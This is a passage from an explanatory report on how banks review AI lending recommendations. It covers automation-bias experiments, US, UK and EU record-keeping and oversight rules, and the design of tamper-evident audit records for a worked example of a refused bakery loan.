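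A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the officer knows that the baker's sales halved because she closed her shop to install a bigger oven. The officer may think this settles the matter and ignore the model's reasons. But if the model rejected her because of her debts, knowing about the oven doesn't resolve that problem. The people who know most about a borrower may therefore be the least inclined to look at an explanation, even though they may gain the most from it.

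These participants were not loan officers, and their bonuses were tiny. A loan officer might have more to gain from an approval, but might also fear having to explain a discriminatory decision to a manager or a court. The experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

### Advice with a person behind it

Reviewers' work can also affect how much other people trust a recommendation. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans. An AI produced recommendations, and bankers then saw them and had the final say. The bankers changed the advice significantly without lowering its average quality, though they could have improved some recommendations and worsened others.

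The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Customers made a first decision, received advice and decided again. They followed advice from a banker with an AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier investments, which left them better off. They followed the joint advice about as closely when the researchers attributed it to a banker without mentioning the AI.

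Customers therefore don't seem to have been responding to the idea that people and AI work better together. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them think it was better. In the branches, the advice differed in content as well as source, so that comparison alone can't show how much of the effect came from the banker's presence. Still, if a banker approves bad advice without reading it, human review could make customers more likely to follow that advice because the banker's name is on it.

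Employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged, according to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. A customer may therefore receive something quite different from what the system recommended, even if the reviewer accepted the recommendation.

Auditors may also give a person's opinion more weight than an AI's. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues found that when evidence contradicted a client's complex accounting estimates, auditors proposed smaller corrections if it came from their firm's AI than if it came from a human specialist. Giving the AI's evidence less weight could let a client's errors stand if the AI is as reliable as the specialist, but would be sensible if the AI is less reliable.

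People don't always prefer human advice. In the credit-rating research, participants stuck to their own first estimates slightly more when the adviser was human than when it was automated. They were estimating a number and got repeated feedback, which may have made it easier to judge an adviser by results.

### Professionals and lay people compared

These studies differ in much more than who took part, so they don't establish that professionals resist AI and lay people follow it.

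| Study | Who decided | Incentives and feedback | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 bankers and personnel staff | A few euros; no feedback | Followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers at one lender | Real loans; defaults counted in evaluations from July 2024 | Changed the AI's terms, probably with some profit on average |
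| Yang and colleagues, first stage | Bankers at one savings bank | Advice for real customers | Changed the AI's advice without lowering its average quality |
| Journal of Management Studies | Several groups, including full-time employees | Feedback over three sessions | Moved towards the AI but stayed closer to their own estimates |
| Chan | Online participants | Real loans; bonus of up to $1 | Usually looked at predictions but often skipped explanations |

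In the credit-rating research, which comes closest to a direct comparison, full-time employees behaved much like the other participants. Evidence elsewhere is mixed. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, while law enforcement and legal professionals gave it more weight than advice from peers or a judge.

An experiment can also be unrealistic even when its participants are professionals. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study were deciding how to earn a few euros from strangers' behaviour in a game, using facts that some of them thought were the wrong ones to use. They had no customer to phone or manager to answer to. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and got some early feedback. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time followed about three quarters of its advice. Professionals can evidently follow an AI much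 more than the bankers did if they have reason to think it is good.

The evidence from Chinese loan officers is the best guide to daily work, but the officers came from one company and could speak to borrowers or learn about their families. An analyst who clears money-laundering alerts may know almost nothing about the customer beyond what is on the screen, and may find that most alerts are false. None of these studies covers that job, so it would be risky to assume the analyst's overrides are as useful as the loan officers'.

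## What do financial rules require firms to record and review?

Financial regulators in the US, EU and UK expect firms to keep detailed records about their models and the customers they turn down, but are much less specific about recording what a reviewer did with a recommendation. A bank deciding what to keep about the baker's application has to consult several texts, some of which are binding law and others unenforceable guidance. Its duties also depend on whether she borrows in her own name or through a company, because several of the rules protect only individuals.

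### Records of the model

From 2011 to 2026, the main US text on this subject was SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a bank will make bad decisions because of a model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

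The new guidance on model risk management sets no enforceable standards. The FDIC tells banks in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that failing to comply with the guidance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if a bank manages a model so badly that it breaks a law or engages in unsafe or unsound practices.

A "model" here is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The baker's credit score would count as a model, but a fixed rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed five times their income would not if it wasn't based on such a theory.

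The agencies describe keeping an inventory of models, with enough information to understand their risks, as "common industry practice". They also say adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a model predicted that 100 of 2,000 approved borrowers would default, and 160 did. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the bank would have reason to adjust or rebuild the model. But this comparison can't reveal wrongful refusals, because it covers only people who got loans.

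SR 11-7 was more useful than the new guidance to a bank that wanted to study its reviewers. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. It said that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision. The part of the new guidance on validation and monitoring has no such passage. Banks can keep tracking overrides, but the guidance no longer tells them to. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had discussed overrides too.

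The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to work out suitable controls. If a bank scores the baker with a statistical model and has a language model write up the reasons for the loan officer, the guidance covers the score but not the write-up. Excluding the write-up seems awkward, since written reasons made people accept more wrong recommendations in several experiments. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

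The UK's approach is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These firms should keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have independent staff validate them. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so the statement could cover a language model that writes text.

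Under SS1/23, firms should also document adjustments to a model's output, including overrides. The authority seems to have had mainly portfolio-wide adjustments in mind, such as adding 10% to all predicted losses before a recession. It is less clear whether this covers an officer overriding the model to approve a single applicant, such as a bakery. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat customers, doesn't intend to introduce rules specific to AI, but the law firm Ropes & Gray says firms should still be able to show how their AI governance works in practice.

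The most detailed list of what to record about a system comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions but has no power to enforce the list. In June 2026 it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation, and said in its announcement that the 12 practices were not an international standard (FSB, 2026). Under the draft, a firm would record why it chose a model, what uses it had approved or prohibited, the main assumptions and limitations, the data sources, who is accountable, and the results of testing and monitoring.

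Some large banks already keep such information in dedicated software that also tracks approvals and shows which models depend on each other. Others, with fewer AI systems, use spreadsheets. For generative AI, the FSB suggested also recording each version of the prompt (the instructions the bank gives the model), the model's settings and, where appropriate, its step-by-step reasoning. That reasoning may help an auditor decide what to ask, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

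### Records of each decision

An auditor can use an inventory to find out which model the bank was using in March, but not what the model recommended for the baker or whether the officer agreed. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of individual decisions. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how a system operated, spot risks and monitor its use.

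The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. The same applies to systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance for individuals. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception, so a bank's payment-fraud detector wouldn't fall under the credit heading. The baker's loan would probably be covered if she trades in her own name, but probably not if a company owns the bakery and the model assesses only the company.

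These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments appear to have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, a date both the European Parliament and the Council had supported. If so, no EU lender has to keep these logs under the Act yet. Lenders should confirm the new date in the consolidated text before planning around it.

The Act doesn't list what a log of a credit decision must contain, and the contents depend on the system's purpose. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A credit log could therefore show that the model scored the baker at 11:04 and recommended refusal, but not that an officer spent nine seconds on the file, because the officer's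 action might be recorded in a separate program.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. Articles 19 and 26 require each to keep the logs under its control. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. If they follow the existing rules on internal governance, they also satisfy the Act's duty to monitor the system. This means they don't need two separate archives, but the quality of the logs then depends on rules that lawmakers mostly wrote before these systems existed.

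US lenders have a narrower but older duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must keep the application, any other recorded information it used in evaluating the applicant, the notice of its decision and its statement of reasons. A score that influenced the refusal counts as "information used", but the regulation doesn't mention the version of the model. If a lender enters details from a written form into a computer that makes the decision alone, the official commentary lets the lender keep only those details. They might show what the lender knew about the baker without being enough to reproduce the score.

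Other rules concern whether anyone could have altered a record. Since amendments took effect in 2023, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission has let securities brokers and dealers keep electronic records in either of two ways. They can use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or they can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must show who made each change, where applicable, and allow the original record to be recreated.

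Suppose an adviser corrects a customer's stated income from $50,000 to $80,000 after a complaint. With unalterable storage, the original entry stays and the correction has to be added as a new entry. With an audit trail, the adviser can change the entry, but an inspector can recover the original figure and see when it changed. Either method would expose an attempt to make a bad recommendation look suitable afterwards. But the rule protects only records that brokers already have to keep, and doesn't require them to record every recommendation an AI makes to staff.

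The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has expected banks to keep something close to a decision log since 2019. Under its high-level principles on AI, banks should make sure their AI applications produce the audit logs needed to track results and investigate when something goes wrong. The principles let banks decide what the logs contain.

Agents will make such records longer. A loan officer's software might fetch bank statements, query a credit bureau, compare the answers and draft a refusal, and an error at any of these steps could decide the case. The FSB draft suggested recording the agent's reasoning each time it makes its own decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent defined success. A reviewer who checked the tool records might find, for example, that the agent had opened the accounts of the baker's relatives. The final version, as quoted in PYMNTS's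 *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' actions and capabilities "can also change over time" as they gain tools or receive new prompts. This is another reason to log individual runs, because an inventory entry from January may not describe how the agent behaves in June.

### Reasons owed to the customer

Regulation B also gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender must normally tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. For a small business like the bakery, with revenue of $1 million or less, the lender can announce the refusal orally and explain the right to reasons when the baker applies, so the baker may have to remember to ask for them.

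The reasons must be the main ones that actually led to the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary doesn't prescribe how to extract reasons from a scoring system, but it describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants, and identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group.

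These methods can give different answers. Suppose a bank uses a points system with a pass mark of 90, and the baker scores 65.

| Factor | Baker's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Debts | 15 | 20 | 33 |
| Years in business | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| Repayment history | 28 | 30 | 32 |

The baker loses most on income (12 points) and years in business (8) when compared with people who only just passed, but on debts (18) and income (15) when compared with all applicants. If the bank gives two reasons, she would conclude from the first method that she should wait a few years, and from the second that she should pay off some debt. Both notices could be lawful. An auditor couldn't check either notice without knowing which method the bank used and what the averages were at the time, so a bank would be wise to record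 both.

The commentary also indirectly requires a record of the reviewer's thinking when a decision combines a score with a person's judgement. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the baker passed the scoring stage and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. If her score fell in a grey band and the officer refused her after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. A bank that records only "refused" can't tell which case applies or give the officer's reasons.

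This makes language models risky to use for writing refusal letters, since the reasons they give may not be the ones that determined the score. "Your income has been unstable" would be a poor reason to give in a notice if most of the points the baker lost were for her debts, even if her income had been unstable.

In the EU, the right comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a firm makes decisions about them by automated means alone. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

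The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

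The bank might, for example, tell the baker that she would have passed with €8,000 less debt. If she complained eight months after the decision, the bank would need her data from that day and the same version of the model to work this out. Neither the ruling nor the GDPR explicitly requires banks to keep old models, but a bank that has overwritten last year's model may struggle to give an accurate answer.

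Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision about the baker, the bank would still have to explain how the model contributed.

### When a person has to be involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

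Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid these rules by having an officer click "confirm". A decision counts as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the country's restrictions on automated decisions, sets a similar test. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement".

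The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the score hadn't counted as a decision, the woman could have had to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

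The legal status of a score can therefore depend on how lenders behave when they see it. If a bank's officers follow 99% of the refusals implied by an outside agency's score, the bank will struggle to claim that the score is just one consideration. But the Court set no threshold, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers are careless, since they may have read every file and found that the score was usually right. A record of what they checked would help to show whether they reviewed the files carefully.

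EU law also gives consumers a right to review of some credit decisions in which a person was already involved. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation, a chance to give their side and a review of the decision. The directive doesn't cover business loans, so the baker could use this right if she borrowed for a new kitchen at home, but not for an oven for the shop. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons but doesn't require human review.

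The AI Act, by contrast, requires oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a customer complains. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

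Knowing about this bias may not be enough to overcome it, as the students in Skitka's flying task showed. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, conclude that the Act only partly provides for the fair decisions it expects oversight to produce. The problems they identify include how the Act splits duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

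The FSB draft is more practical, and describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Under the draft, firms would reward staff for the quality of their reviews, track when staff override recommendations and look for patterns. They would also investigate people who always approve what an agent proposes, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping. The attention to incentives is justified because officers at the Chinese lender who were behind colleagues in number of approvals made worse changes to the AI's terms. Training in automation bias would not have removed the pressure to catch up.

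### Doubts about human review

Some of the officials responsible for these expectations doubt that firms can rely so heavily on human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 senior figures at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a "human in the loop", a person who approves each of a system's decisions before it takes effect.

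The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that financial rules were not written for autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability instead.

A loan officer who reviews 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If an agent takes 30 actions per file and the officer has to approve every one, that leaves 24 seconds per action and no time to think about the loan. The officer would almost certainly start approving actions without reading them.

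The Bank of England runs a consortium of experts from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are their own and not the Bank's policy. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member expected the number and types of error to become hard to detect as firms use more AI. Firms might then need to monitor the parts of a system in real time, instead of only its outputs. Other members thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as AI agents moved from back offices to markets. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one group still listed a human in the loop among the features that could make generative AI easier to explain, along with auditable documentation of decisions.

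These doubts are stronger for agents' individual actions than for decisions like the baker's. A bank can let an agent fetch bank statements without asking for approval and still have a person decide whether to refuse a loan. Breeden's remark was about "all agent actions" and is not an argument against reviewing refusals.

For customers, holding a firm accountable for its overall results also doesn't replace reviewing individual cases. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 automated lending decisions, 1% of them wrong, and carefully reviews a random 500. It would expect to find about five errors, enough to estimate that the true error rate is between 0.3% and 2.3%. That estimate could be very useful to the board, but the other 95 or so customers with wrong decisions would get no help unless they complained.

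Corrêa and colleagues give three arguments for keeping people involved: people may catch errors and bias, there is someone to hold responsible, and a person can respond to an individual's circumstances. Experiments have tested the first argument most, and the results, including the Joint Research Centre's, are not encouraging. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but they think oversight still seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's perspective.

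The argument from responsibility is that a court can't punish a scoring model or order it to compensate the baker, which is true however well reviewers catch errors. This is a reason to make a person or company responsible, but the law can do that without requiring anyone to review each file. If a bank gives an officer 24 seconds per approval and then blames the officer for a bad one, it has someone to hold responsible, but the decision is no safer.

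The third argument seems the best reason to keep reviewers in lending, though it concerns information at least as much as empathy. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a struggling student is caring for siblings at home. A loan officer can likewise phone the baker and learn about the new hotel contract. The results from the Chinese lender suggest that this argument supports review only by people who can find information the model didn't have.

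The FSB seems to have moved towards concentrating human oversight on higher-risk uses. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, calls more intensive oversight critical in those uses. Under the guidance, firms should also set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. For example, a bank might let an agent request documents freely but require approval before the agent refuses anyone or moves more than €1,000. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans.

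A trigger based on the model's confidence score will let overconfident mistakes through without review. If the bank also reviewed some cases at random, it would have a chance of finding them.

### How long records must last

Many retention periods are short compared with the life of a loan. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. For the baker's business loan, the period is 12 months. For a business with revenue above $1 million, it can be as little as 60 days, unless the business asks the lender to give reasons for the decision or keep the records. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

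Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank that deletes the baker's file after 12 months may have complied with Regulation B but be unable to defend itself, or to help her, in the fourth year. Deleting records early also limits what a bank can learn from its decisions. If it keeps its model's logs for only six months, the general minimum in the AI Act, it can't check what the officer saw when a borrower defaults after 18 months.

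In Europe, the GDPR forbids firms from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A bank can justify keeping a refused applicant's file while a legal claim remains possible, but would find it harder to justify keeping her bank statements for 20 years in case they prove useful for research. It could instead delete or anonymise the personal details and keep the recommendation, the officer's decision and the outcome for longer, provided nobody could trace them back to her.

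The table gives the main duties. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring depend on the postponed date above.

| Duty | Source | Who must comply | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a model inventory and documentation; monitor models and analyse outcomes | US guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2) | Nobody is bound; most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets | None set |
| Keep a model inventory; document and validate models | SS1/23 (supervisory expectations) | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with approved internal capital models | None set |
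| Document AI uses; track overrides | FSB sound practices, June 2026 draft | Voluntary, for all financial institutions | None set |
| Keep technical documentation | AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market; financial institutions keep it with their other regulatory documentation |
| Log events automatically | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least six months; financial institutions keep logs with their other regulatory documentation |
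| Produce audit logs for AI | Hong Kong Monetary Authority principles, 2019 | Banks in Hong Kong | An appropriate period |
| Keep applications and the information used to assess them | Regulation B | US lenders | 25 months for consumers; 12 months for small businesses; at least 60 days for larger ones |
| Use unalterable storage or an audit trail for electronic records | SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers and dealers | Three or six years for many records |
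| Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Regulation B | US lenders | Same as for applications |
| Explain the logic of automated decisions; allow human intervention | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that make such decisions about individuals | No longer than necessary |
| Explain and review automated credit assessments on request | Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders to consumers in the EU | Depends on national law |
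| Design for human oversight; assign competent people to it | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers (design) and deployers (staffing) of high-risk systems | No separate period |

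## What must an audit record contain so that someone else can reconstruct the decision?

Suppose the baker complains eight months after the bank refused her loan. The loan officer has left, and the bank has replaced the model that scored her. An investigator who knows nothing about the case has to find out what the model recommended, why, and what the officer did with the recommendation. Financial rules mostly leave the details of these records to the bank, so it has to work out in advance what the investigator will ask. The investigator can answer most of these questions from a good record, but it may still contain mistakes or lies, even if nobody can secretly alter it.

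### Debugging logs and audit records

A bank's software already writes logs, mainly so that engineers can find faults. A log entry for the baker might read "11:04:10, scoring request completed, 212 ms". The entry shows that the model was working, but the investigator can't use it to work out why the model recommended refusal.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that logs and audit records should differ because they have different readers. A developer reads a log while fixing a fault, whereas an auditor may read an audit record years later, with little access to the rest of the system. Every decision should therefore have an audit record with the same fields, and each record should make sense on its own and reveal any later changes to it.

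US lending law in effect sets a more specific test, because a lender must be able to recover the actual reasons for each refusal. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports that most software frameworks for AI agents produce logs good enough for debugging, but that none could meet the legal test in the paper's own consumer-credit system without extra software.

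### One refused loan, field by field

The table shows a possible record for the baker, using the points system with a pass mark of 90 on which she scored 65.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | 4417 | Which entries concern this refusal? | Nobody can connect the score, the officer's notes and the letter |
| Inputs as they stood | Income $31,000 (tax return); debts $46,000 (credit bureau, 3 March); three years in business; no missed payments | What did the model know about her? | The investigator may test the model on today's figures |
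| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; lending policy 17 | Which rules applied that day? | The investigator may blame or clear the wrong model |
| Score and threshold | 65; pass mark 90 | How far was she from passing? | Nobody can tell whether a low score or a high pass mark led to the refusal |
| Principal reasons | Income (12 points short) and years in business (8 short), compared with applicants at or just above the pass mark | Was the refusal letter accurate? | The bank has to work out the reasons again, perhaps by another method |
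| What the reviewer was shown | "Refuse", the score and both reasons, before the file; bank statements one click away | Could the officer have spotted a mistake? | A careless officer looks the same as one who lacked information |
| Reviewer's action and reason | Confirmed: "income too low for repayments" | Did a person consider the case? | A reviewed refusal looks the same as an automatic one |
| Times | Score 11:04:10; file opened 11:05:02; decision 11:13:40; letter 11:13:41 | Did the review come before the letter? | A check that someone added later could pass for a review |
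| Identities | Officer 2093, authorised to decide loans up to $50,000 | Who decided, and were they allowed to? | The investigator has nobody to question |

The record must contain a copy of the inputs the model used. A link to the baker's customer file isn't enough, because the bank will keep updating that file. If her income has since risen to $58,000, an investigator who looked it up today might think the model had used the wrong figure.

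The record should include the policy version as well as the model version. If the bank had raised its pass mark from 60 to 90 on 1 March, the baker's 65 points would have been enough in February but not in March. An investigator who knew only her score and the model version might look for a fault in the model when the new pass mark had caused the rejection.

The easiest field to forget is the one for what the reviewer was shown. In several experiments, written reasons made people accept more wrong recommendations, so an investigator needs to know whether the officer saw any such reasons. The bank could store the exact text, or the screen version and the values that filled it. It could also record which documents the officer opened, although the officer may have opened a bank statement without reading it. According to the timestamps, the officer decided eight and a half minutes after opening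 the file, but may have spent most of that time on the phone.

If the officer had approved the loan, the record would need both the model's "refuse" and the officer's "approve". A system that replaced the first with the second would erase the disagreement.

### Proposals for a standard format

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. None covered all four areas Solozobov looked for: what a model produced, which rules the system applied, how other systems contributed, and how people oversaw the decision. The decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks requests against rules, came closest. It records the rule's version, input and result, but has no place for a model's confidence or a person's override.

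The survey also serves as an argument for Solozobov's own format, the Decision Event Schema, which covers all four areas. Some of the other formats weren't designed to cover those areas. CloudEvents, for example, is a standard envelope for sending data between systems, so a bank could put a complete loan record inside it.

The schema has six groups of fields, one for each property a record needs in Solozobov's companion framework. Each property corresponds to a way records tend to get worse over time.

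| Property | What the fields cover | How the record can get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic completeness | Inputs and circumstances | Stored inputs no longer match what the system really used |
| Causal reconstructability | Rules, model and how the system combined them | The system's logic changes but the format doesn't |
| Cross-system coupling | Systems that fed into the decision or used it | Engineers add connections without recording them |
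| Evidence of decision quality | Confidence, data quality and level of risk | Staff under pressure let the measurements lapse |
| Independence of human judgement | Who overrode the system, when and why | Overrides become so routine that nobody examines them |
| Temporal evidence | Times, order of events and protection against changes | Outcomes arrive too late for anyone to connect them to the decision |

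Solozobov found support for five of these properties in other researchers' work and added the sixth, cross-system coupling, which is useful for a bank that buys scores from a credit agency. Solozobov argues that the six are enough to reconstruct a decision, but hasn't tested this by giving investigators real cases. Solozobov also concedes that staff could come to fill in these fields without thinking, as they might with any form.

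The schema records too little about accepted recommendations for a bank that wants to check its reviewers. An entry must include the officer's identity and reason if the officer overrides the model, but if the officer accepts the recommendation, it only has to state that no override took place. A careful review can therefore look the same as a careless one. The bank most needs detail about accepted recommendations because over-reliance occurs only when officers accept them.

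The bank could fix this by logging every review as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires an identity and a reason. The schema has no dedicated field for what the officer saw, but the bank could list it among the inputs to that decision.

Solozobov allows shorter entries for systems that make decisions very quickly, but a lender has little reason to use them because full entries need little storage. Solozobov estimates 5 to 20 kilobytes per full entry, so 10,000 loan decisions would need at most about 200 megabytes.

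### Replaying a decision isn't the same as judging it

A bank may store enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was a good one. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, explains that replaying means running the same inputs through the same model and getting the same output. To judge the decision, an investigator also needs evidence about whether the inputs were right, whether the model suited the case and whether someone should have overridden the output.

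Suppose the baker's $31,000 income came from the year she closed her shop for six months to install a bigger oven. A replay would give 65 points every time. The record would accurately show what the model received, but her income that year would still be a poor guide to what she can repay.

Errors like this can remain hidden for a long time. Solozobov gives the example of a fraudulent payment that should have had a risk score of 0.85 but got 0.62 because the data was out of date. The score fell below the threshold for review, so nobody opened a case, and the log entry looked just like one for a legitimate payment. The bank could find such errors by comparing stored inputs with their original sources, which is a good reason to record where each input came from.

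How much evidence a system produces without extra logging depends on its design. Solozobov judges that a system of fixed rules automatically covers five of the six properties, a model combined with fixed rules covers three, a model with a human reviewer covers one, and a team of AI agents covers none. These counts are one author's judgements, not measurements. They also make the model with a human reviewer look worse than it needs to, because its score rises from 17% to 58% if evidence that the bank could recover with extra software earns half credit.

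### Saving the record before the letter goes out

Many systems release a decision first and write the log entry in the background, which is faster. If the computer crashes before writing the entry, an applicant can get a refusal letter from a bank that has no record of why. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that software cannot avoid this trade-off. To guarantee that a record survives a crash, a system has to wait until the record is on disk before it releases the decision.

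Beshane built a prototype that issues a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the record was safely on disk. Tests on one computer measured how much waiting for the record to be saved slowed the system.

| Method | Median time per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Record handed over, no wait for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
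| Wait until the record is on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

Waiting for the disk is more than 100 times slower, but a lender would hardly notice. At 240 decisions per second, the prototype could save 10,000 loan decisions in under a minute. A card network that handles thousands of payments per second would have a much harder choice. The test used a simple rule instead of a real scoring model, but with a slower model, the wait for the disk would be a smaller share of the total time.

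If a save fails, the prototype stops taking requests so that it doesn't leave a gap in the record. That seems right for loan refusals, which can usually wait an hour. Stopping would be riskier for a fraud detector, because the bank would have to hold up every payment or let them all through unchecked.

A fire can destroy a record on disk, so the bank also needs a copy somewhere else. If the bank saves the record before sending the letter, the letter may still fail to go out. The bank should therefore log when the letter is sent as a separate entry, or its records may include refusals that the customer never received.

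When information arrives later, such as a complaint or the result of an appeal, the bank should add it as a new entry that refers to the original. Editing the original would make it impossible to see what the bank knew when it made the decision.

### How to make changes detectable

A hash function turns any text into a short code called a digest. Changing even one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it:

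new digest = hash(previous digest + new entry)

Here is a chain for the baker's refusal, with invented digests much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous digest | Content | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Model recommends refusal | 7b1e |
| 2 | 7b1e | Officer confirms refusal | c94a |
| 3 | c94a | Bank sends letter | 20d7 |

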